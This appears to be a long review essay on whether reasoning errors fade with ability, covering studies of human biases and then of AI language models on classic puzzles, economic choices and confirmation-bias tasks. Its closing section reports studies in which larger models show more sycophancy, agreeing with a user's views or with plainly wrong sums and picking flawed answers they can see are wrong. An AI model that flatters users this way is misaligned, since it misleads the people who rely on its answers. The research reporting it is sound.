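*On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008) reports seven studies, which found that many well-known errors had no correlation with cognitive ability. These errors included anchoring, base-rate neglect, framing effects (choosing differently when the same facts are worded differently) and the sunk-cost effect (persisting with something because of what one has already spent on it).

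In a further experiment, Stanovich and West found four errors that more able people did tend to avoid:

- **Denominator neglect**, such as preferring 8 winning tickets in 100 to 1 in 10 because 8 is the larger number.
- **Probability matching**, the habit of choosing an option only as often as it wins.
- **Belief bias**, or judging an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true.
- **Matching bias** on the card problem, which means turning over the cards that the rule mentions.

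Probability matching fits the first half of the prediction well, since a more capable mind can run more of the mental simulations that reduce it. Anchoring doesn't fit, because if people anchor by stopping their adjustments too early, those who find each step easier should get closer to the right answer. This is the second result against that explanation, after the Nairobi experiment.

Bénabou and Tirole treat an error as a sign of a motive if people with more analytical skill make it just as often as others. These results make that a poor test, because more able people also seem just as likely to let the last digit of a phone number influence their estimates, and nobody benefits from doing so.

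Stanovich writes in *What intelligence tests miss*, an article for the British Psychological Society, that several of these errors are "quite independent of intelligence if run in between-subjects designs". In such a design, each person sees only one version of a problem. One group might see a low anchor and another a high one, and the researchers check whether the gap between the groups' answers is smaller among more intelligent people. Because participants can't compare the two versions, they get no hint that the anchor is there to mislead them.

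Seeing both versions of a problem gives a person a strong hint. The best-known example is the Linda problem, which describes a woman in a way that suggests she is a feminist activist. Most people say Linda is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This is the conjunction fallacy, since every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Intelligence makes little difference when each group rates only one statement, but more intelligent people do better when they see both, as later results in this section confirm.

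### Intelligence and one's own opinions

Myside bias is judging or producing evidence in favour of one's own prior opinion. Stanovich and West tested it by telling Americans that a certain car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. One group read that the car was German and that the United States was considering banning it. The other read that the car was a Ford Explorer and that Germany was considering banning it. In the first group 78.4% favoured the ban, but in the second only 51.4% did. The gap was as large among participants above the median in intelligence as among those below it.

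Some of that gap might reflect knowledge, since Americans who see Ford Explorers every day could reasonably doubt the statistic. Other experiments don't have this problem. Toplak and Stanovich asked students to write arguments for and against making students pay the full cost of their university education. The students wrote more arguments for their own side, and the imbalance didn't correlate with ability. Paul Klaczynski and his colleagues gave people flawed experiments to criticise. Those with better verbal ability wrote better criticism overall, but they were just as inclined as everyone else to be harsher on experiments whose conclusions they disliked.

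Stanovich and West also compared the opinions of a large group of students with their personal circumstances. Smokers were less likely than others to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful, and heavier drinkers were less likely to accept the risks of alcohol. The researchers found such a bias on fifteen issues, and it was not smaller in the more able half of the group on any of them. If ability reduced the bias much, the more able half should have shown less of it on at least a few issues, even in a group made up only of students.

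Ability does help when the task tells people to set their opinions aside. Consider this argument:

- All things that are smoked are good for the health.
- Cigarettes are smoked.
- Therefore, cigarettes are good for the health.

The conclusion is false, but it follows from the premises. Researchers who use arguments like this in experiments tell participants to suppose that the premises are true and to judge only whether the conclusion follows. More intelligent people then do better. Stanovich and his colleagues think this is because everyone has received the same warning, so the only remaining task is to set aside what they know about cigarettes, which takes mental effort. The students writing about tuition fees received no such warning, and people seldom get one in daily life.

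Intelligent people don't seem to know how prone they are to bias. West, Russell Meserve and Stanovich (2012), in *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot*, described common biases to participants and asked how prone they and other people were to each one. Most people rated themselves as less prone than others, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. Participants with higher cognitive ability had, if anything, a slightly larger blind spot. People without the blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases, which suggests that able people weren't simply right to expect fewer errors than average.

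Myside bias is only loosely an incentive-driven error. A smoker has a reason to want second-hand smoke to be harmless, but someone may also favour their own side in an argument because its points come to mind first. The findings support the second half of the prediction to the extent that the bias comes from wanting a conclusion to be true.

### Whether numerate people are more partisan

Dan Kahan's experiment on political data suggests something worse, that ability makes motivated errors larger. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, gave 1,111 American adults a test of numeracy, or skill with numbers, and then a table of results to interpret. For some the table was about a ban on carrying concealed handguns. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* works through one version of the problem:

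| | Crime increased | Crime decreased |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 |

Crime rose in 223 of the 298 cities with a ban (75%) and in 107 of the 128 without one (84%), so cities with a ban did better. A hasty reader will conclude that the ban made things worse if they notice only that crime rose in 223 cities with a ban and not in the other 75, or that it rose in 223 cities with a ban and 107 without one. Kahan and colleagues swapped the column headings for other participants, which reversed the correct answer. They showed still others the same numbers as results from a skin cream trial.

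Most participants (59%) got the problem wrong. When the data were about a skin cream, more numerate people did better whichever answer was correct. When the data were about a gun ban, numeracy helped much more if the correct answer suited a person's politics. People whose side the data supported were more likely to answer correctly than people whose side the data contradicted, by 25 percentage points among the less numerate and 45 among the highly numerate.

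Kahan and colleagues attribute this to the shortcuts. People who like the hasty answer accept it, while those who dislike it look harder at the table, where only the numerate are likely to find the correct answer. On this account, skill widens the partisan gap because people use it mainly when the hasty answer is unwelcome, though it doesn't make anyone less accurate.

The original estimate of the difference between the two gaps was imprecise, at 20 points with a margin of error of 16. Kahan and a co-author later argued that failed replications might have used samples that were too small or unrepresentative of Americans.

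Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, designed their replication to meet that objection. They recruited 2,355 people from a panel that represents the US population, after one of the original researchers agreed that the panel was suitable. They preregistered the study, recording their plan before collecting the data. They used the numbers from the original study and added four divisive topics besides gun control, including health care and illegal immigration.

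More numerate people were more accurate, by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the answer suited their politics. On gun control, the pattern leaned the opposite way from Kahan's. The partisan gap was 19 points among people below the median in numeracy and 2 points among those above it, but this difference was not statistically significant. Only the taxation problem gave a result like Kahan's, and that wasn't significant either.

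Stagnaro and colleagues count one earlier team that reproduced Kahan's result (in Australia), six papers that failed to reproduce it, and three with mixed results. People disagree about how to count some of these. Stagnaro and colleagues class *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) as mixed, while *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, a philosophical article, lists it among the failures and calls the science "hardly settled". "Hardly settled" seems too generous to the original finding, because the replication that best meets Kahan's own requirements was twice as large and found an effect of almost exactly zero.

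The replication does support the more modest claim that numerate people make fewer errors in total but have the same partisan bias. Across the five topics, people were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics, and numeracy did not change this. The gap was still 8.1 points after Stagnaro and colleagues controlled for people's existing beliefs about the facts. The pattern resembles that of verbally able people, who wrote better criticism but were no fairer.

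People's bias towards conclusions they prefer varies by topic. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, an experiment with 1,114 people, Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on tables about masks, vaccines and lockdowns. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* reports that people favoured results that matched their attitudes. More numerate participants were better at telling apart the outcomes of two fictitious studies, but the data were inconclusive on whether numeracy affected the bias towards a preferred conclusion.

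### What happens when researchers combine several tests

Studies that give each person several tests of rationality and combine the scores find a much stronger relation between intelligence and rational thinking than the results so far suggest.

In *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021) gave 331 people aged 18 to 35 ten tests of cognitive ability and four of rationality. About half had never been to college, so the range of ability was wider than in most of this research. The correlation between general intelligence and rationality was 0.54, which means the two share about 29% of their variation (0.54 squared).

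Earlier studies that combined tests found similar correlations. Burgoyne and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.61 between a set of decision-making tasks and a test of visual reasoning, and one of 0.53 between scores on the SAT, an American university entrance exam, and a composite by Stanovich and West. The highest figure they cite, 0.695, comes from Stanovich's twenty-part test of rational thinking.

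Single tests can miss a relation of this size because they are unreliable. Reliability measures how consistently a test ranks people, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for perfect consistency. A test with seven questions on the conjunction fallacy, some of them badly worded, will rank people partly by luck, and luck has no correlation with intelligence. The standard formula is

observed r = true r × √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

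In Burgoyne and colleagues' data, a test of base-rate neglect had a reliability of 0.46, and a test of visual puzzles had 0.81. If the true correlation is 0.54, the formula gives

0.54 × √(0.46 × 0.81) = 0.33

They observed the same correlation between those two tests, but most other pairs had lower ones. For the card problem, none was above 0.19, partly because it was so hard that only 6% of answers to its abstract version were correct. When nearly everyone fails, there is little difference between people for intelligence to explain. Burgoyne and colleagues avoided much of the noise by estimating what the rationality tests had in common and comparing it with what the ability tests had in common.

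Their method also has a weakness, because the result depends on which tests they include. On a second test of base-rate neglect, with problems like the cancer question in Nairobi, the more intelligent participants gave less accurate answers. The researchers left this test out of the combined measure because it would have made the measure hard to interpret. They suggest that the questions were confusing, and some did omit information needed for the answer. Still, the figure of 0.54 comes from the three tests that remained after they removed the one with the opposite result. The combined measure also mostly reflects skill with probabilities, and includes neither anchoring nor myside bias.

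The relationship between intelligence and base-rate neglect changes with the way the problem is posed, so it makes little sense to ask whether intelligence reduces the error in general. Base-rate neglect was unrelated to ability in Stanovich and West's between-subjects experiments, and it was related to ability in opposite directions on Burgoyne and colleagues' two tests. *Who uses base rates and P(D/~H)?* (Stanovich and West, 1998), which used another format and over 900 participants, found that people who adjusted properly for the information in a probability problem had higher ability scores.

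The combined tests and the between-subjects experiments are therefore compatible. Unreliable measurement explains part of the difference between their results. Hints explain another part, because a test that shows both statements about Linda side by side prompts people to compare them. But unreliable measurement is a poor explanation for why ability had no effect on myside bias. In Klaczynski's and Stagnaro's studies, ability clearly affected overall accuracy on the same tasks, so the measures were reliable enough to detect an effect of ability.

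Control over attention may be the ability that matters most. People with more working memory did better on the rationality tests (r = 0.44), but this correlation almost vanished once Burgoyne and colleagues controlled for how well people could resist distraction and suppress an automatic response.

### Knowing the rule, noticing that it applies, and overriding the first answer

Stanovich explains the mixed results with three conditions for avoiding an error. A person must know the relevant rule, notice that their first answer may break it, and have the capacity to suppress that answer while working out a better one. Intelligence tests mainly measure that capacity, so intelligence should predict success only on tasks where most people already know the rule and something prompts them to use it.

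On the cancer problem, people usually fail at the first condition, which may be why the large bonus in Nairobi achieved so little. On the bat-and-ball puzzle they fail at the second, because they know how to add but don't notice that the tempting answer needs checking. In the argument about cigarettes, the instructions alert participants to the need to check, so success depends on their capacity. In between-subjects anchoring studies, by contrast, nothing warns people that the number has affected them, so they don't use their spare capacity to correct for it.

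Klaczynski's *Heuristics and biases* (2014), a study of 216 undergraduates, provides some direct evidence that numeracy, general ability and the inclination to reflect work together, since the three interacted in predicting correct answers. Schubert, Ferreira and colleagues (2021) distinguish ability from that inclination. In their account, ability helps people represent a problem separately from their beliefs, while a disposition towards critical thinking helps them detect and override their first response.

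The explanation could become circular. If ability predicts success on a task, defenders of the explanation can say that people noticed the problem, and if it doesn't, they can say that people failed to notice. The warning about prior beliefs partly avoids this because the experimenter controls it, but the studies being compared used different tasks, with arguments about cigarettes in one and tuition fees in another. A stronger test would be to give everyone the same task and warn a random half. If the explanation is right, ability should matter much more in the warned group.

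Thompson et al. (2018) complicates the third condition. In the study, 224 people judged problems in which a stereotype suggested one answer and the statistics another, and they were told which of the two to base their answer on. Half had to answer under a strict deadline. People with low capacity found it easier to answer by stereotype, as the theory predicts. People with high capacity did better with the statistics, even under the deadline, and the statistics interfered when they had to answer by stereotype. Their first answer was often correct, so they didn't need to override it.

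Practice is a likely reason. *Acquired Knowledge and Bias Susceptibility* (Burič, 2023) describes a model in which a thoroughly learned rule becomes automatic, which makes a conflict between the rule and a misleading intuition very easy to detect. If so, ability may reduce errors largely by helping people, years before the test, to learn rules until they can apply them without effort. A bigger AI model could likewise stop making an error because of what it learned in training, without using any more computation to answer.

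## Comparisons of AI models on classic reasoning errors

AI models differ in size far more than human brains do, so they allow a test over a wider range of whether errors fade as capability grows. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023) compared ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to GPT-4, with 455 people on puzzles like those psychologists use to trick people into mistakes. The models are long out of date, but the result still matters because the errors first became more common across successive models and then became rare.

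The 150 puzzles were new, written in the style of the Cognitive Reflection Test, because the original questions and answers were probably in the models' training data. In one, a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days, and the question is when the cave was half full. The correct answer is 59 days, though the tempting answer is 30.

| | Correct | Tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
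| GPT-3 babbage (small) | 15% | under 5% |
| GPT-3 curie (larger) | 15% | 21% |
| GPT-3 davinci-003 (largest) | 5% | 80% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 96% | 0% |
| People | 38% | 55% |

The smallest models rarely made this error because they didn't understand the question. GPT-1 answered one puzzle with "a lot". Babbage and curie got 15% right, but mostly by luck, because they tended to repeat a number from the question and in some puzzles that number is the answer. To make the error of answering 30 days, a model has to recognize that the question is about half of something. A rise in this error can therefore be a sign of progress, though anyone who had tracked it only up to GPT-3 would have expected larger models to do worse.

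Model size probably doesn't explain why the error disappeared. OpenAI made the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT by training davinci-003 further, so the two are likely to be about equally large. Davinci-003 could also do the arithmetic but, like people who say the ball costs 10, didn't recognize that it was needed. In an earlier version of the study, *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) removed the phrase "more than" from the bat-and-ball puzzles, and davinci-003 then solved all of them. On another type of puzzle, two solved examples raised its accuracy from 2% to 92%.

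The ChatGPT models usually wrote out their working, but they kept most of their accuracy when told to give only the answer. Hagendorff and colleagues suspect that the models' training had included many similar puzzles. That explanation is less convincing for the results on another 50 trick questions, which varied much more. One question put the Sagrada Família in the wrong city and asked who designed it. Davinci-003 spotted the false premise in 18% of the questions and GPT-4 in 88%. The researchers counted an answer as falling for the trick only if the model knew the relevant fact when asked about it separately.

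### Better beliefs, more human preferences

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve models: a large model, a smaller one and a predecessor from each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Each model answered the same 16 questions 100 times. Nearly all the models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results describe past improvements and may not hold for current systems.

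Ten of the questions concern beliefs, and their right answers follow from logic or probability theory. In one, about 45 babies are born each day in a larger hospital and about 15 in a smaller one, and the task is to say which hospital had more days in a year when over 60% of the babies were boys. Most people say the numbers were about the same. But the probability that at least 10 of 15 babies are boys is 15.1%, while the probability that at least 28 of 45 are boys is 6.8%. The small hospital should therefore have about 55 such days a year and the large one about 25. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the small hospital every time, and Llama 3 70B did so 88% of the time.

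The newer and larger models did much better on these questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly in most of its attempts, while the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash answered five and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two. Across the four companies, the large models were 41 percentage points more likely to give the rational answer than their predecessors and 24 points more likely than the smaller models.

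The successes were uneven, though. Another question concerns the average height of the men who register at two post offices, 25 a day at one and 100 at the other. It tests the same principle as the hospital question, that small samples produce extreme results more often. Llama 3 70B got it wrong all 100 times. GPT-4 got it right but failed a third question on sample size, about guessing which colour of bead is more common in an urn. Each bead goes back before the next draw, so only the number of draws matters, but GPT-4 preferred nine draws from an urn of 10 beads to 15 draws from an urn of 100. A model that understood why sample size matters should get all three questions right. The hospital question is by far the best known of the three, so memory may have helped the models answer it.

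Bini and colleagues also had six models forecast a series of numbers from a chart. Each value in a series was a fixed share of the previous value plus random noise. If the share is 20% and the latest value is 50, the best forecast for the next value is 10. The large models came close to the true share, whereas the smaller ones expected too much of the latest value to carry over, as people do. But when forecasting five steps ahead, where the best forecast is almost zero, the large models also expected too much to carry over. The stopping rule for anchoring predicts this pattern, in which the error fades on an easy task and returns on a harder one.

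The other six questions concern preferences, and on these the trend was the opposite. An answer counts as human-like here if most people give it and it departs from expected utility theory. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six questions, Claude 3 Haiku (a small, newer model) to three, and Claude 3 Opus to four. Newer models were 27 percentage points more likely than their predecessors to give human-like answers. Larger models were 22 points more likely to do so than smaller ones, but that difference was not statistically significant.

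One of these questions has two parts:

- You receive $1,000. Then choose between a 50% chance of winning another $1,000 and a sure gain of $500.
- You receive $2,000. Then choose between a 50% chance of losing $1,000 and a sure loss of $500.

In both parts of the problem, the gamble leaves you with $1,000 or $2,000 at equal odds, and the sure option leaves you with $1,500. Most people take the sure option in the first part and gamble in the second, because the second part describes the same outcomes as losses. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro switched in the same way in all 100 attempts, while Llama 3 70B never did.

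Switching is a fairly clear mistake, because the two choices contradict each other. Other human-like preferences are less clearly mistakes. Bini and colleagues score a model as rational if it accepts a coin toss that wins $110 or loses $100, and as human-like if it declines. But someone who needs their last $100 for food would be wise to decline. Even in the two-part question, a model that gambled both times would not count as rational, though its choices would be consistent.

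It is also unclear what the model's task is, since it has no money to lose. Switching is a success if the task is to answer as a typical person would, but a failure if it is to give sound financial advice. These answers therefore can't be clearly classified as capacity-limited errors, or as incentive-driven ones, which would require evidence that somebody had rewarded such answers.

Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human feedback rewards models for sharing people's attitudes to risk, because people may prefer answers that match their own. The study didn't test this, which would take an experiment that changes the reward. All twelve models, including the older ones, had some training on human feedback, so the amount or kind of feedback might explain the difference between generations, but its presence alone can't.

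The comparison by size has a similar problem. Bini and colleagues treat GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4, but OpenAI released GPT-4o a year after GPT-4, and it scores slightly higher on a standard test of knowledge. Google trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to imitate Gemini 1.5 Pro. Only the two Llama 3 models differ mainly in size, with similar designs and training data.

### One family in several sizes

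*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study that allows a cleaner comparison. The researchers worked with psychologists to write 220 everyday scenarios covering eight biases, varied the details automatically, and collected over 2.8 million answers from 45 models. The share of biased answers ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for the smallest version of Qwen2.5, a Chinese model family tested in seven sizes. The table gives this share for four of those sizes, measured in billions of parameters.

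| Bias | 0.5 | 7 | 32 | 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability (judging what comes easily to mind as likelier) | 36% | 20% | 5% | 2% |
| Confirmation | 60% | 5% | 8% | 9% |
| Anchoring | 44% | 42% | 28% | 24% |
| Framing | 70% | 64% | 40% | 44% |
| Interpretation (reading a good or bad meaning into something ambiguous) | 79% | 49% | 29% | 36% |
| Overattribution (blaming character, not circumstances) | 54% | 40% | 42% | 33% |
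| Prospect theory (giving losses too much weight) | 59% | 38% | 34% | 37% |
| Representativeness (judging by resemblance to a type) | 57% | 53% | 60% | 60% |
| Average | 57% | 39% | 31% | 31% |

The average falls by almost half as models grow to 32 billion parameters, then levels off. Knipper and colleagues saw the same levelling off across the 45 models. Availability bias nearly disappears, as expected if it comes from limited capacity. Anchoring falls more slowly, and representativeness doesn't fall at all.

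Some of the representativeness questions have debatable answers, so the results don't establish that larger models can't outgrow this error. In the paper's illustration, one of two people is an electrician and the other a therapist. One wears overalls and boots, the other a shirt and dress trousers. Knipper and colleagues count it as bias to guess that the person in the shirt is the therapist, because they consider either equally likely. But clothes are evidence about someone's job, and a model that learned more about the world would have more reason to use them. The row for prospect theory has the same weakness. In one example, the researchers count it as bias to prefer a guaranteed 100 coins to a gamble worth 150 on average.

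Framing questions have clearer answers. A patient choosing between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate should choose the first, whose success rate is 89%. The largest Qwen2.5 model still gave biased answers to 44% of the framing questions. GPT-4.1 gave them to 19% and o4-mini to 6%, so the error isn't inevitable. But those models differ from Qwen2.5 in training as well as size.

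The scoring probably understates how much model size helps. A program matched each reply to one of the options and counted any reply that didn't match the biased option, even an irrelevant one, as resisting the bias. A confused model can therefore look unbiased, as GPT-1 did when it almost never gave the tempting answer to Hagendorff and colleagues' puzzles.

### Famous problems in disguise

The most famous reasoning problems appear with their solutions in many textbooks and web pages, so a model may get them right from memory. *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) tested eight models, including ChatGPT 5.4, each with and without written reasoning. Average accuracy was 96% on 50 ordinary textbook probability exercises but 59% on 20 problems designed to mislead intuition, many of them disguised versions of known ones. The best score on the misleading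 problems was 84%. The models solved most of the famous paradoxes almost perfectly in their original form, but their performance dropped by over 20% on average when the researchers changed the story and kept the structure.

Memory can even produce an error that a beginner might avoid. In the Monty Hall problem, one of three doors hides a car and the other two hide no prize. You choose a door, the host (who knows where the car is) opens a losing door you didn't choose, and you may switch to the remaining one. Switching wins two times in three. Avena and colleagues put a sheep behind each losing door. One sheep belongs to a billionaire who will pay a fortune for its return, so you want that sheep, not the car. The host can't tell the sheep apart. He opens a door you didn't choose that hides a sheep, picking at random if there are two, and you see the ordinary sheep.

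If you first chose the valuable sheep, the host was certain to show you the ordinary one. If you chose the car, there was an even chance he would show it. If you chose the ordinary sheep, he couldn't have shown it to you. So you are twice as likely to have chosen the valuable sheep as the car, and you should stay. Several models said to switch, which is the right answer to the famous version of the problem.

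Neither limited capacity nor incentives explains this error well, since the calculation is short and nobody rewarded the wrong answer. The models had learned the famous problem so thoroughly that they may not have checked whether they were being given the same one. A larger model with a better memory could be more prone to this error unless it was also better at checking.

The 20% drop is only a rough measure of how much the models relied on memory. Some of the stronger models recognised the original problem despite the disguise, so the drop would understate their reliance.

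Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, avoided famous problems by writing an exam of 60 graduate-level economics problems and keeping it unpublished. He gave it to 38 models, with and without a passage that looks relevant but doesn't change the answer. A typical problem is about 226 words long, and the passage adds about 37.

The models answered 58.7% of the original problems correctly, and adding the passage lowered their accuracy by 12.3 percentage points. Accuracy fell for 37 of the 38 models, by up to 27.3 points, and rose by 0.2 points for the other, Claude Sonnet 4. Models that reason by default lost about as much accuracy as models that can't reason. On average, the models also rated the problems as easier when the passage was included. Asking for a full explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points but didn't reduce the drop caused by the passage.

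Since the problems were new, the models can't have memorised the answers. The passage served none of their aims, so this looks like a failure to pick out what matters, which more capability should fix. The exam provides little evidence of that so far, because stronger models lost accuracy too. But Akimitsu compared the passage only with no passage. A dull paragraph of the same length might also have lowered accuracy, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being misled from the effect of having more to read.

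### Models that imitate people

A model may also make a human error because it copied the habit from human writing, which would fit Itzhak and colleagues' results. One might expect such copying to be strongest when somebody asks for it. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, gave six models a real person's answers to a survey and asked them to answer further questions as that person would. The people in the survey had shown 16 classic effects. The imitations reproduced few of them:

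| Model | Human effects reproduced, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 5 |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6 |
| DeepSeek V3-0324 | 7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 7 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 11 |

None of the models showed denominator neglect, and only DeepSeek V4-Flash showed myside bias. On a test of probability matching, all of them chose the option that wins most often, compared with only 30% of people. Another test uses a vaccine scenario to see whether people judge harmful acts more harshly than harmful inaction. About 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine, while the five models with reported figures refused it in fewer than 10% of cases.

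So a model doesn't automatically copy human errors, even when it is told to act like a particular human. But avoiding an error in one test doesn't always mean the model is free of it. The anchoring question asked how many countries there are in Africa, and Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct number, 54, in 99.95% of its answers. An anchor can't influence an estimate if the model already knows the answer. The students in Nairobi, by contrast, had to guess how long light takes to reach Jupiter. To test whether a model anchors, a researcher has to ask about something it doesn't know.

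The models in this study were supposed to answer as people do, so a correct answer counted as a failure if the person would have got the question wrong. DeepSeek V4-Flash made more human errors than the two earlier DeepSeek models, which may mean that it was better at the task. If so, more capable models could make more human errors whenever they interpret their task as imitating people.

Bini and colleagues tried to correct the models they tested by telling them to think of themselves as rational investors. This raised the share of rational answers by about 4 percentage points on preference questions and 3 on belief questions. When they added a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings about human mistakes, with an instruction to avoid them, the share of rational answers on three questions about gambles fell by 29 points. Bini and colleagues suggest that the extra information overloaded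 the models. But a long set of instructions for calculating expected utility had no significant effect, so the summary's content may have mattered more than its length. Its detailed description of how people choose could have led the models to choose the same way. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that prompts meant to reduce bias slightly lowered accuracy on judgement problems in three models, although similar prompts greatly reduced the models' tendency to pick the first option.

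If copying explained most errors, most wrong answers would be the ones people give. This was true of Davinci-003 on puzzles designed to have one tempting wrong answer. But *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, which examined the reasoning as well as the answers, reports that most incorrect responses from a set of older models did not match any known human bias. Human-like errors were most common in GPT-3.5, at 21.7% of its responses. The errors are probably a mix of ones copied from people and ones that people wouldn't make.

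### Why tests of confirmation bias disagree

Zhang and Ma found almost no myside bias, but the evidence on confirmation bias is mixed. Some tests suggest that models have largely outgrown it. In Knipper and colleagues' scenarios, even the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model showed it only 5% of the time. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini beat people on the Wason card problem in English, Hebrew and Russian, except for ChatGPT in Russian. However, two other studies from 2026 find confirmation bias in nearly every model tested.

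The first of these, *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), adapted a game that Wason invented in 1960. The player sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule, guesses the rule, and proposes three more numbers to learn whether they also fit. If the numbers are 2, 4, 6, you might guess "even numbers going up by two". Proposing 8, 10, 12 would get a yes if your guess were right, but also if the rule were "any increasing numbers". Proposing 1, 2, 3 is more useful because those numbers don't fit your guess, so a yes would prove it wrong.

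Models had up to 45 turns, and most of their proposals were ones that their own guess allowed, which are the less useful kind. Qwen3-32B in thinking mode made about one proposal that its guess ruled out for every seven that its guess allowed, and it found the rule in 41% of games. Gemini 2.5 Pro made about two for every three and found the rule in 73%. With thinking on, increasing Qwen3's size from 8 to 32 billion parameters raised success from 21% to 41% but hardly changed the ratio of ruled-out to allowed proposals. Switching thinking on also raised success without raising that ratio.

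Testing examples that you expect to fit the rule is sometimes useful. If you guess "even numbers" and the rule is actually "even numbers going up by two", then 8, 2, 6 fits your guess but gets a no, which refutes it. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this but say it matters less in their study because their hidden rules are generally broad. They found that prompts designed to make people consider opposites or alternatives raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%, so the models could evidently test their guesses better than they did without such prompts.

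*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested how nine models, including GPT-5.1 and several versions of Gemma 4, revise their conclusions. It used invented words so that models could not rely on memorised facts. A problem might state that kitylus normally glow and that Atool is a kitylu, from which the model should conclude that Atool glows. More facts then arrive one at a time, and some overturn the conclusion. Nearly all the models responded more accurately to facts that supported their current conclusion than to facts that overturned it. Several correctly identified a new fact as weakening the conclusion but then repeated the conclusion.

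A simpler tendency to repeat the last answer could produce the same gap. The right answer stays the same when a fact supports the model's belief and changes when a fact defeats it, so a model with this tendency would do well in the first case and badly in the second, whatever the facts were about.

These results are compatible with the more reassuring ones because the tasks are different. A multiple-choice question sets out the alternatives, and the card problem is also famous. In Zhang and Ma's survey, the opinion at stake belonged to the person the model was imitating. In the other two studies, the model had already given an answer earlier in the conversation and had to find or accept a reason to abandon it. We would expect this difference from Stanovich's account of human errors, since he argues that ability helps most when something alerts people to the need to check.

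Treating the models' stubbornness as motivated would be a mistake. Neither Jhaveri and colleagues nor Sadhu and colleagues rewarded the models for keeping their first answer, and keeping a wrong one made them fail the task.

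## Comparisons of AI models on flattery, self-favouring and cheating

Some errors are in fact rewarded, at least in training. The second half of the prediction is that these errors won't fade while the rewards stay the same. Companies seldom publish what they rewarded, so comparisons between their models rarely test this prediction cleanly.

### Agreeing with the user

In early tests, sycophancy grew with model size. Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, gave models a short biography of a user and then a question about politics, philosophy or AI research. Larger models more often chose the answer that such a user would probably prefer. This happened even before any training on human feedback, so reward can't be the whole explanation. A model that has only learned to predict text may agree because the rest of a text usually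 fits its opening, and a larger model is better at guessing what the person in the biography thinks. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, found the same trend in Google models of up to 540 billion parameters. In the same study, models agreed with a plainly wrong sum if the user did, though they rejected it otherwise.

A later study suggests that sycophancy rises with size while another error falls. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Psychoanalytic Perspective on VLM Behaviour*, tested models that read images, using 40,000 questions about 2,000 photographs. Each set began with a multiple-choice question that had no fully correct option. For example, every option might describe an object as a mixture of its real colour and a false one. The researchers then repeated the question and asked whether it contained a mistake,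 first without further instructions and then with an instruction not to be sycophantic. They classified the models that had picked a flawed option by their two replies:

- **No, then no:** authority bias, because the model seems to trust whatever the question says.
- **No, then yes:** Type I sycophancy, because the model admits the mistake only after the instruction.
- **Yes, then yes:** Type II sycophancy, because the model picks a flawed option even though it can identify the mistake.
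- **Yes, then no:** logical inconsistency.

The table gives the results for one family, Qwen2.5-VL, by size in billions of parameters.

| Size | Authority bias | Type I | Type II | Inconsistent | Avoided the flawed options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| 7 | 38% | 28% | 20% | 1% | 12% |
| 32 | 40% | 13% | 27% | 3% | 17% |
| 72 | 16% | 5% | 53% | 9% | 16% |

The two types of sycophancy together rise from almost nothing to 58%, while authority bias falls from 93% to 16%. Most of the other families show similar but less steady trends. In the two LLaVA-NeXT families, sycophancy falls and authority bias rises, and GPT-4o was about 12 percentage points less sycophantic than the smaller GPT-4o mini.

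These figures are weaker evidence of flattery than they look. The shares in each row add up to 100%, so when larger models accept fewer flawed questions as valid, some other share has to rise. Most of the increase is in Type II, and the first question offered no way to reject all the options. Picking the nearest option and then pointing out that the question is faulty isn't flattery. When 120 students took a short version of the test, 31% of their responses were also Type II.

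The missing option can't explain everything. When another version added the option "else", the largest Qwen model chose it only 44% of the time, compared with 81% for the students. But in that version the model wasn't asked whether the question contained a mistake, and it may look for mistakes only when something prompts it to, as Stanovich argues people do. Type I is better evidence of a tendency to please, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't rise steadily with size. It peaks in the 7-billion model and then falls. They also acknowledge that some Type II answers may come from confusion.

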